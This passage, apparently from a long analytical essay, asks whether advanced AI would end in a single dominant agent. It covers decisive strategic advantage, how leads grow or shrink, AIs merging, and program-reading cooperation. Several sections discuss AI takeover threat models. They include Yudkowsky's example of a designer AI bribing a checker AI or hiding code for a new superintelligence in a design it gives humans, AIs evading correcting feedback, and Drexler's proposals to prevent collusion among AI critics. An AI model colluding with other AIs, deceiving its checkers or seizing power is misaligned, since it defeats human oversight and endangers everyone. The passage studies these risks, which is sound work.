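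McCluskey's main worry is that AIs might deal fairly with one another but treat humans, the weaker party, much as humans treat cats. Cats have been remarkably successful at getting humans to feed them, but humans also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats have no say in it. He concluded that checks and balances between AIs would at best leave humans in a precarious position. He gave a 50 per cent chance that Drexler's ideas would provide enough time to use superintelligent advice to find a more stable arrangement.

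### Enforcement

The quilt and the voluntary framework both need rules that powerful agents will obey. Suppose an agent's strength is proportional to its resources and allies can combine their strength. Among ten equal agents, any two can overpower a third that breaks the rules. An agent with 30 per cent of all resources is harder to restrain, because the others must combine more than three-sevenths of their strength to overpower it. Once an agent has more than half, the others cannot stop it even if they all combine. The Foresight Institute chapter acknowledges that voluntary cooperation can break down if one entity grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger.

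Trouble can start well before that. Punishing a strong agent is a burden on whoever does it, so each of the others would prefer to leave it to somebody else. They could all contribute to a common police force, but then someone must collect the contributions and make sure the police don't take over.

Leibo and colleagues consider what would happen if AI systems became powerful enough to manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to correct them. They say people should design decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger under attack, and make sure no patch of the quilt becomes dominant. They describe what a solution would have to achieve without explaining how to achieve it.

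Their own example of coercion is also hard to reconcile with having many centres of authority. After the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated schools were unconstitutional, the federal government was able to enforce desegregation on states that resisted because it was stronger than they were. The separate branches of the US government check one another, but within a state that has courts and an army. Relations between countries are a better model of order without a top authority. Countries trade and keep most of their treaties, but they sometimes go to war.

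A shared enforcement system may therefore already be a weak singleton. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A system that could reliably stop any member or alliance of members from seizing power would meet the first condition. If it also had final authority over taxes and territory, it would meet the second, even if that authority were divided among a hundred institutions. A system that prevented conquest and did nothing else would fall only slightly short, because it would still need a way to decide what counted as conquest. Without one, the strongest members would decide for themselves.

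So the case for order without a common objective is stronger than the case for order without a common power. The members of a weak singleton need to agree only that certain outcomes, such as one of them seizing control, are worse than the alternatives. But they would have to set up the system before any one of them could defeat the rest, because an agent that could would have little reason to accept it.

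## The case that one optimiser would dominate

Rules can restrain every member of a society only while no member is strong enough to defeat the rest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that one AI project might become that strong. He called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other respects big enough for "complete world domination". By this definition, a project could have the advantage and never use it.

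We can set out the case for dominance in four premises:

1. One project can get far ahead of all the others.
2. A big enough lead in capability gives the leader control over its rivals.
3. The leader would take that control.
4. The rivals could not recover afterwards.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 41 per cent chance.

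### How a lead grows

Suppose two projects each double their capability every four months, and one is four months ahead. The leader is always one doubling ahead, so it stays twice as capable as the other project, even as the absolute gap widens from 2 against 1 to 2,000 against 1,000.

Now suppose that growth is hyperbolic, which means that capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed date in the future. Growth takes this form when the growth rate is itself proportional to capability, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the follower traces the same curve four months later, the ratio between them is (T + 4 − t)/(T − t), with time in months. If we set the leader's capability at 1 a year before its T, the figures are:

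| Months before the leader's T | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 5 |

The follower stays four months behind, but the amount of progress made in four months keeps growing. The formula gives infinity at T, so real growth would have to slow before then. The important thing is how large the ratio gets before growth slows.

A lead can also shrink even if the follower does nothing special to catch up. If capability grows with the square of the time since a project started, a leader eight months in is four times as capable as a follower four months in. When the leader is 40 months in and the follower 36, the leader is only 1.23 times as capable.

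*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, quotes a similar example from Bostrom. A project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader takes nine months to reach what Bostrom called the crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to finish. It therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

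### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about such leads in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both expected AI to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether one project could outgrow everyone else combined.

Yudkowsky thought one optimiser could dominate, because an AI that improved its own design would also get better at improving it. He compared this to the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When each neutron led on average to slightly less than one new neutron, the reaction died out. At about 1.0006 new neutrons, it kept growing, though the reactor had hardly changed. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to die out or to explode in the same way, since anything in between would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. He also pointed out that humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees have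 not, although their brains are built much alike and the human brain is only a few times larger.

Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, and he thought it might double within weeks or months in a future era. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together. The first farmers and the first industrialists did not end up owning everything, because their methods spread and they gained from trading with other people. Hanson also doubted that intelligence depended on a few deep insights. If it depended on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, a project working alone would have to out-invent the rest of the world, and would do better to buy most of what it needed.

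Yudkowsky and Hanson could both have been right about a good deal, because Yudkowsky's reactor analogy concerns how fast capability grows, while Hanson's argument from history concerns whether the growth stays in one place. An economy could grow explosively without anyone getting far ahead if every improvement spread quickly. The chimpanzee comparison is a weak guide to whether improvements would spread, because chimpanzees cannot copy the human brain, whereas an AI company can copy a rival's design. Industrial history is also an imperfect guide, because Britain's rivals had decades to catch up.

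### Copying the leader

Suppose the follower in the hyperbolic example does the same research as before but also copies the leader. The table gives the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's when copying alone would close none, a tenth or half of the remaining gap each month.

| Months before the leader's T | No copying | A tenth a month | Half a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
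| 4 | 2 | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.89 | 1.01 |

Slow copying delays the leader's escape, and fast copying almost eliminates the lead. If growth is exponential, even slow copying closes the gap. A leader that starts out twice as capable as its rivals is about 1.2 times as capable after a year and 1.05 times after two. If growth is hyperbolic, the lead eventually widens again, because near T the leader grows faster than anyone can copy it. But if rivals close half the gap each month, the leader is still only about 1.2 times as capable one day before T.

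In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers how much rivals would copy a leader. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for parts of the 20th century by adopting existing technologies. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also hack the leader, train their own models on the outputs of a system it sells, or buy one of its robots and take it apart.

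A leader could keep its discoveries secret, but it would lose the income from selling them. Secrecy might become easier once AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would know anything worth stealing. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and Davidson says he is most uncertain about this.

### Leads among present models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for longer than 98 days.

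These figures exaggerate the turnover because they count models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then its o1 led for 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Some of the changes were also too small to be statistically significant. In Epoch AI's figures to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, which is practically a tie.

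Weaker competitors are fairly close behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had found a three-month gap in October 2025. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

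So far, AI development has looked more like what Hanson expected than what Yudkowsky expected. No company has kept a large public lead for long, and knowledge spreads, or people rediscover it, within months. But a narrow lead today is weak evidence about what would happen if AI began to drive its own progress. In the hyperbolic example, a leader with a four-month head start is only a third more capable than its rival a year before the leader's T, and the figures up to that point might look much like the present ones.

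The index also depends on published test results, so it would understate the lead of a company that kept its best model for its own research. A company would have the most reason to do this when the model was most useful for research.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. A single speedup is consistent with hyperbolic growth, which would keep getting steeper, but we would also expect one if every leading company adopted a good new method.

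### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replies that such a machine might not, because new ideas might become harder to find or some other input might run short. The paper examines the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and every other outside input stayed fixed.

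The condition resembles the one for Fermi's reactor. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises monthly progress by more than 1 per cent, the growth rate goes up and a leader draws away from a follower on the same path. If monthly progress rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential and the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. If it rises by less, the growth rate falls and the ratio shrinks. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the equivalent rise has been well below 1 per cent.

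In AI there is an extra effect, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help people find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength from three quantities:

- The return to research. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so 1 per cent more effort eventually gives about 1 per cent more efficiency.
- The effect of efficiency on capability. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch index.
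- The effect of capability on research effort. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those 0.065 points must add at least 1 per cent to research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent per point.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but they expect the effect of each point to grow.

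The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain because it depends on an estimate that efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of tenfold and 2.5-fold yearly gains. With the other inputs unchanged, a tenfold gain roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below their estimate of 9 per cent. A 2.5-fold gain raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. Nobody outside the companies has good data on several of these quantities, so the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for determining whether an explosion has begun.

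An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing power needed for that process to zero, the total would fall only by half. High-quality data or computing power for experiments might also run short. Or AI might become much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and coding, while improving slowly at other tasks. A brief acceleration could still produce a dominant agent if the leader gained control before it ended. Cunningham and colleagues think that a small gap in technical skill between companies could become a large gap in capability and power.

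### From capability to control

More capability does not always bring more control. A superintelligence could not beat a competent child at noughts and crosses, because the child can force a draw. The United States produces hundreds of times as much as North Korea but cannot invade it without putting Seoul at risk. A leading optimiser may likewise face rivals that are far weaker but still too dangerous to attack.

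Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the problem with three lengths of time. The attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself, and the lag is how far behind the leader it started. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If attack and defence take equally long, the leader always wins, because it started first. If its lead averages 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the leader is almost certain to win. If its lead averages 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, its chance of winning is about 0.3 per cent. Both examples allow for a few days' variation. A lead of several months could therefore be decisive or nearly useless, depending on how hard it is to attack.

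Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research on a pattern in computer security, in which small investments favour attack and large ones may favour defence. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The defender has only a one in ten chance of having repaired the flaw the attacker found. If the defender finds nine, the attacker's one flaw has only a one in ten chance of working, and if the defender finds all ten, the attack fails. Cheap AI labour could therefore help defenders, if they had enough time to use it.

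If a defence takes so few resources that the leader must be ten times as capable to overcome it, a leader with a four-month head start on the hyperbolic curve reaches that ratio about two weeks before T. If the leader must be 100 times as capable, it does so little more than a day before T. To overcome the defence, the leader would need growth to stay hyperbolic almost until T, and would have to build and use its weapons in the time left.

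Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, against Bostrom, that the shape of growth does not matter, because only the three times affect the result. This is true in their basic model, where the times are fixed, but a more capable leader could presumably prepare an attack faster. They accept that the shape could matter if the chance of success depended on relative capability.

Their model also assumes that a completed defence works against every future attack, which probably makes defence look too easy. Real defences protect against particular kinds of attack. A country with excellent air defences may have no protection against an engineered virus, and nobody can prepare for a weapon they have not imagined. The best reason to think a large lead would bring control is that the leader could choose where to attack. But the leader would also have to be confident that it had found every way its rivals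 could retaliate.

### Outgrowing the world

A leader might dominate without attacking anyone. In the Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether a country could grow until the rest of the world no longer mattered economically. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

His argument begins with superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. AI that could do both mental and physical work would let a country turn output into more labour and that labour into more output. If larger economies then grew faster, a trading bloc that started with 55 per cent of world output and grew hyperbolically would, in theory, reach infinite output at a finite time, T. Its share of world output would be about 59 per cent halfway to T, 76 per cent after 90 per cent of that time, and 96 per cent after 99 per cent of it.

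The bloc needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise everyone else could trade together and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a comparable gain would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

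No country makes everything it needs, so one that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate, for example, the many steps in making advanced computer chips. Davidson doesn't find this objection convincing, because a country that expected to double its output every year or even every week might accept a temporary loss.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. American companies might have the best AI, but most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. A German manufacturer could pay for American AI to show its staff how to build robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks such an effort is most likely from an American-led bloc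 that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A single company could coordinate more easily than a country but would start much smaller. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To exceed that, a company with $1 trillion would need its capital to double every month for nine months, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AI could do all human work, but he later decided that faster doubling was more plausible if a burst of progress in AI software came first. He still thinks one company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, and a government would have strong reasons to intervene.

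### Whether the leader would use its lead

An agent that could take control might still prefer not to try. Suppose it values victory at 100, peaceful coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If its rivals would do little in response, so that a failed attack is worth 50, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failed attacks worse for the attacker, and giving AI systems goals that limit how much they can value any outcome, so that victory would be worth little more than peace.

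Having more rivals also discourages attack. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of nine rivals has only about a 39 per cent chance of defeating them all, if the chances are independent. An agent may also not know whether it is the leader, and if it prepares an attack instead of a defence, a rival that is secretly ahead could destroy it. But waiting is risky too, because a rival might overtake it later. The agents in the basic model cannot bargain, but agreements between near-equals could change the result completely.

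The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom discussed this case in *Superintelligence* and thought an AI might show less restraint, because it might have goals that no amount of resources would satisfy, and it would not need to keep officials and soldiers on its side. The case also shows how difficult it is to know when an advantage is decisive, because the United States had few bombs in those years and the Soviet Union had a very large army.

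### Whether rivals could recover

Even a huge lead can be temporary. If two projects approach the same technological limits, the follower reaches them a few months after the leader and the gap disappears. To stay ahead, the leader would have to make its advantage permanent before then. Bostrom suggested it could use its superior technology to stop others catching up, especially in fields that mattered for its security. He also warned that creating a singleton by force would be risky if its opponents still had significant power.

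The leader could instead take resources that nobody owns yet. In the Forethought essay, Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If every country claimed part of the solar system in proportion to its economy, their relative shares would not change. But a country that briefly had 90 per cent of world output could claim 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, and its rivals could not undo this by copying its technology. The first country to arrive would gain even more if it could keep the others out. A later Forethought discussion considered why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket was flying.

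The possible victims might anticipate this. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world's output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who joined the first bloc would have to worry about being left out of the second. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could hold a bloc together, and that AI might let its members make binding promises never to split. But then all 100 people might be able to make such promises before anyone was excluded.

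## The case that capable agents would merge

Agents that could make unbreakable promises could unite by merging, without one conquering the rest. So a civilisation might reach a single goal even if no agent ever got far ahead of the others.

### Trade and merger

The argument goes back to Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to an early mailing list about advanced AI. Dai considered two companies that could gain by cooperating. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when an organisation's managers don't fully share its owners' aims. For example, a merged company has more managers to supervise.

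Two AIs can also build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it.

For example, one AI wants bridges and the other wants telescopes, and each owns half of the north and half of the south. The north can produce 10 bridges or 2 telescopes, and the south 2 bridges or 10 telescopes. If each AI uses its land for its own purpose, they end up with 6 bridges and 6 telescopes. A successor that valued a bridge and a telescope equally would make 10 of each.

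The AIs could get the same result by swapping land, so these gains alone don't favour a merger. Dai's point was that merging could achieve them at a lower cost. Trading costs recur with every deal, whereas the AIs need to check their successor only while they build it. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving which program an existing AI was running. If trade cost the pair 2 units a year, and building and checking a successor cost 50 units once, the merger would break even after 25 years. Two companies that merged and replaced 2 units of yearly trading costs with 3 units of yearly agency costs would be worse off every year.

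Dai concluded that, if this is right, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton. But the comparison assumes that the successor has no lasting agency costs. An AI that ran thousands of factories would need parts that acted on local information, and if Tivy is right about sub-agents, those parts would develop their own aims. The merger would then replace costs between two agents with costs inside one, as company mergers do.

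Dai also considered minds that could modify themselves but not merge. They could all adopt the same combined utility function if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. He pointed out that this process might stop short of a singleton, because once only two blocs were left, there would be no third party. The blocs could build a machine to supervise the exchange, but each would have to make sure the other had not tampered with it. They could also take turns changing themselves in small steps, but this would fail if one became strong enough along the way to seize the rest.

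Two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described rational AIs that would refuse to merge on these terms. One gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 unit if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. Both get nothing if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. If the AIs knew in advance which goal that was, the AI with the other goal would refuse. (Dai found that different priors can cause a similar refusal.)

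The AIs could get round this by tossing a coin they both trusted and building a successor with the winner's goal. Each would have about an even chance of getting what it wanted, which is better than a ruinous war. The universe would end up, by agreement, with one AI's goal rather than a compromise between the two.

### A bargain over 100 units

The case for merging is strongest where ordinary bargaining fails. Suppose two agents contest 100 units of resources, and a fight would destroy 20 and leave the winner with 80. At even odds, each agent expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting, so both prefer an even split, which gives them 50 each.

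If each agent privately believes that it would win with probability 0.7, each expects 56 units from fighting. Together they would need 112, so no split of the 100 units satisfies both. A split is still possible with some optimism, as long as their two estimates add up to no more than 1.25. More destructive weapons would also make a split easier to reach. If a fight destroyed 40 units, each agent would expect only 42 from fighting and would again accept an even split.

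The political scientist James Fearon studied this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to it, and he asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. He thought it wasn't enough to say that both sides expected to win, because they could share their information and correct their estimates. But a weak state gains by seeming strong, so its rival has reason to doubt what it says. A state with a secret advantage, such as a plan for a surprise attack, may lose that advantage by proving it exists.

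Fearon also showed that states that agree about the odds can still fight if they can't trust each other to keep a settlement. Suppose the two agents are evenly matched today, but one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year. It will then expect 72 units from a fight and refuse less, so the weakening agent will get at most 28. The weakening agent expects 40 from fighting now, so it will attack at once unless it gains a lot from a year of peace. Both agents would prefer an even split that lasted.

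Fearon's remaining explanation was that the prize might be impossible to divide. He thought this less important, because states can usually compensate each other in some other way.

A merger would keep the agents from breaking a settlement, because once both had given their resources to a successor with fixed weights on their goals, neither could demand better terms later. If they could not divide a prize, a coin toss could settle who got it. Merging would help less with private information, because the agents would still have to agree on the weights, and each would want to seem strong while they negotiated.

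It is not clear how merging agents should weight their utility functions. *Gains from trade* describes a project at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford that looked for a single way to resolve negotiations. The researchers came to favour maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, but every way of choosing the weights had problems.

If the weights depend on strength, agents have a reason to arm before they merge. In the example above, an agent that raised its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 would expect 56 units from a fight, and its rival would expect 24. If they avoided the fight and split the 20 units they saved equally, they would get 66 and 34. The first agent would therefore gain by spending up to 16 units on weapons. If both spent 10, the odds would be even again and each would be left with 40, the same as they would have expected from fighting without arming.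 Agents that foresaw this might skip the arms race and agree on the weights it would have produced, but each would need to know how well the other could have armed.

### Agents that read each other's programs

People can rely on courts to enforce many of their agreements. AI systems might not need courts if they could read each other's programs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), where each player in a game submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move.

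In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 3 points each. If one player switched to any other program, the other player's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1 point. Neither has a reason to switch, even though they play only once and nobody punishes defectors.

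Requiring an exact copy is too strict, because two programs that did the same thing would defect against each other if one had an extra comment in its code. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead studied a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Two such programs might seem to be stuck, since each needs to know what the other will do. They can cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. Here, P is the statement that both programs cooperate, and the argument goes as follows:

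1. Assume that P has a proof.
2. Each program will then find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. A program that finds such a proof cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
4. The system has now proved that if P has a proof, then P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The programs find the proof and cooperate.

This version sets no limit on how long the programs can search. In *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), Andrew Critch proved a similar result for programs that stop searching after a certain number of steps, provided the limit is high enough.

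Whether two programs cooperate depends heavily on the details of their design. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, considered a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more generous. The same five steps prove this if P is now the statement that both programs defect.

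Agents that can read each other's programs must also agree on which bargain to choose. Tennenholtz showed that programs could support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes an arrangement that gives one player 4 points on average and the other 1.5. If each player insists on a different arrangement, they might both defect.

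### Programs that nobody can check

These results assume that each agent reads the program the other really runs. A dishonest agent could show its rival a cooperative program and run a different one. To rule this out, the rival would have to check which computers controlled the agent's weapons, what program they were running and whether anyone could replace that program later.

The successor in Dai's proposal avoids part of the difficulty because both parties can watch it being built from the start. But each party must also show that it has handed over everything. An AI that kept a secret factory and a copy of itself could wait until the other had disarmed.

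The problem is harder if the agents are neural networks. The code that runs a network is fairly short, but what the network does depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can currently prove from those numbers that a large network will keep a promise in every situation. The network may not be able to either, so an honest AI might be unable to prove that it was honest.

Two networks could perhaps merge without writing down their utility functions, by isolating the parts of themselves that evaluate outcomes and training a successor to maximise a weighted average of the two evaluations. This would work only if those parts could be separated from the rest of each network. If merging brought large gains, AIs with separable parts of this kind might outcompete AIs without them.

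Agents can sometimes cooperate without proof. Suppose your opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma predicts your choice correctly with probability p, and then copies the choice it predicts. On average you get 3p if you cooperate and p + 5(1 − p) if you defect. Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. So a fairly good understanding of each other might be enough, as long as your opponent also has a reason not to exploit you when it predicts you will cooperate.

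The required accuracy rises with how much you would lose if betrayed. If you lost 20 points by cooperating with a defector, p would have to be above 93 per cent. A merger is an extreme case, because an agent that gives away everything it owns cannot recover if the other agent has deceived it. AIs may therefore be able to trade safely, or cooperate on particular projects, long before they can merge safely.

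### Twenty superintelligences

Yudkowsky went further in item 34 of *AGI Ruin*, arguing that humans could not take part in agreements between superintelligences, partly because humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences. He thought that 20 superintelligences with different utility functions would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

In item 35, on plans to play AIs off against each other, Yudkowsky wrote that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent". In his example, people ask one AI to design a nanosystem (a machine built at the scale of molecules) and another to check the design. The designer secretly wants staples and the checker paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approved its design, if the checker could verify the commitment. Alternatively, the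 design could contain hidden code for a new superintelligence that would visibly divide the universe between them, which is close to Dai's merger.

But agents can behave as a single agent without sharing an objective. If one of the AIs in the example could safely take the whole universe, the outcome would depend greatly on which one it was. Their deal unifies them only if it binds them permanently, for instance because they have given all their power to the new superintelligence. A temporary alliance would be just as bad for the humans they deceived.

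Yudkowsky has since been cautious about how such a world would develop. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, says it is not obvious whether there will be several superhuman AIs of comparable ability. It also says that one AI might dominate the others, or that several AIs might build a successor to represent their combined goals or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition.

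Some writers think AIs would have a selfish reason to include humans in their agreements. *The case for AI property rights* compares humans to the people of Alaska, who own roughly $1 trillion of property. The other 49 states could change the constitution, defeat Alaska in a war and take that property. One reason they don't is that people elsewhere would then fear losing their own property, and would stop working and investing. AIs that robbed humans would likewise give each other reason to fear being robbed next.

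This is a good argument about AIs that remain separate and can't fully trust each other. It doesn't apply to AIs that have merged, because they no longer have separate property to lose. Even separate owners can feel secure while they rob outsiders. When European powers took over most of Africa in the late 19th century, people in Paris and London went on investing.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) are less optimistic about what self-interest would achieve under present law. They use game theory to argue that humans and AIs will probably face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the dominant strategy for each side is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, despite the great harm the conflict would do. They propose giving AIs some of the rights companies have, including rights to own property and make contracts. Contracts would let humans and AIs make binding promises without reading each other's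 minds, but only while courts could enforce them against whichever side was stronger.

### Whether collusion is fragile

Drexler argued in 2022 that superintelligent systems would not inevitably collude, and restated his case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He argues that collusion is easiest between a few similar systems that can communicate freely, observe each other's actions and deal with each other repeatedly. It is also easier if a plot can succeed even if some systems refuse to join.

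Designers can arrange the opposite conditions by asking several AI systems for a plan and having others, with different training and tasks, look for flaws in it. They can also limit which systems communicate, and use fixed models that don't remember earlier questions. A plot would then have to get past every critic, and the plotters might not know which systems were the critics.

The number of critics matters less than how different they are. If each of ten critics has an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a plot, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 11 per cent. If they are ten copies of one model that always make the same choice, that chance rises to 80 per cent.

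Designers can also reward informers. If 20 AIs planned to seize 100 units of resources and share them equally, each would get 5. Any of them would do better to accept a reward of 10 for exposing the plot, even if the plot was certain to succeed. But the informer would have to trust the humans to deliver the reward, and an agent that always wanted more would prefer a twentieth of the universe to anything people could offer.

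Yudkowsky replied to Drexler that if 20 entities much smarter than you could all do better by cooperating, it was hubris to think you could make them defect. Their goals would not have to be similar. Suppose two AIs each want the whole universe and nothing else. Each would get nothing if they failed to cooperate and humans switched them both off, but would have a 50 per cent chance of getting everything it wants if they defeated the humans and then tossed a coin for the universe. Only AIs with exactly opposed goals would have nothing to gain from each other, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could specify goals precisely enough to build such a pair.

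This reply is convincing if the AIs care about the long-term future and understand their situation. It is weaker against the systems Drexler has in mind, which might have no aim beyond answering the question in front of them and so would not want half the universe. Drexler also claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, not that all would. Yudkowsky conceded that in some possible sets of 20 superintelligences, one would defect, but he doubted that people could find such a set with present training methods in the time they had.

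He also accepted that people might get weaker AI systems not to cooperate with each other, but asked how anyone could use those systems to stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. This is his best answer to Drexler, because it applies even if Drexler is right about collusion. Drexler replied that the weaker systems could be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences, and that people could use them to build strong ones before the more dangerous AIs arrived. Whether this would work depends on how long it takes to build a defence and how quickly a stronger AI could find a way around it.

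Drexler's conditions also depend on someone being in charge of the systems. Independent AIs in a large civilisation would remember past dealings and could talk to anyone they liked, so they would have more opportunity to combine. But AIs belonging to rival companies or governments might be unable to inspect each other, while each owner could inspect its own. An AI would then find it easier to make credible promises to its owner than to other AIs.

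Nobody has a general theory of how these factors combine. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, is still looking to support work that would show, in general, how collusion depends on things such as the number of agents, how similar they are and how they communicate.

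## Whether a joint objective can be defined

When agents with different goals merge, they need a way to derive a single goal for their successor. Economists have worked on this problem since about 1950, mostly with voters and governments in mind. A group has many possible joint objectives if its members agree about the facts and can compare their utilities. A joint objective is harder to define when either condition fails.

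### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three agents rank three plans for the same stretch of river.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Dam | Port | Reserve |
| Ben | Port | Reserve | Dam |
| Cleo | Reserve | Dam | Port |

Ann and Cleo prefer the dam to the port, Ann and Ben prefer the port to the reserve, and Ben and Cleo prefer the reserve to the dam. Whichever plan the group adopts, a majority wants to replace it with another. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each agent's ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century.

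Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered every procedure that takes the members' rankings and produces a complete and transitive ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions that he imposed:

- Unrestricted Domain: the procedure works whatever coherent rankings the members have.
- Weak Pareto: if every member prefers X to Y, so does the group.
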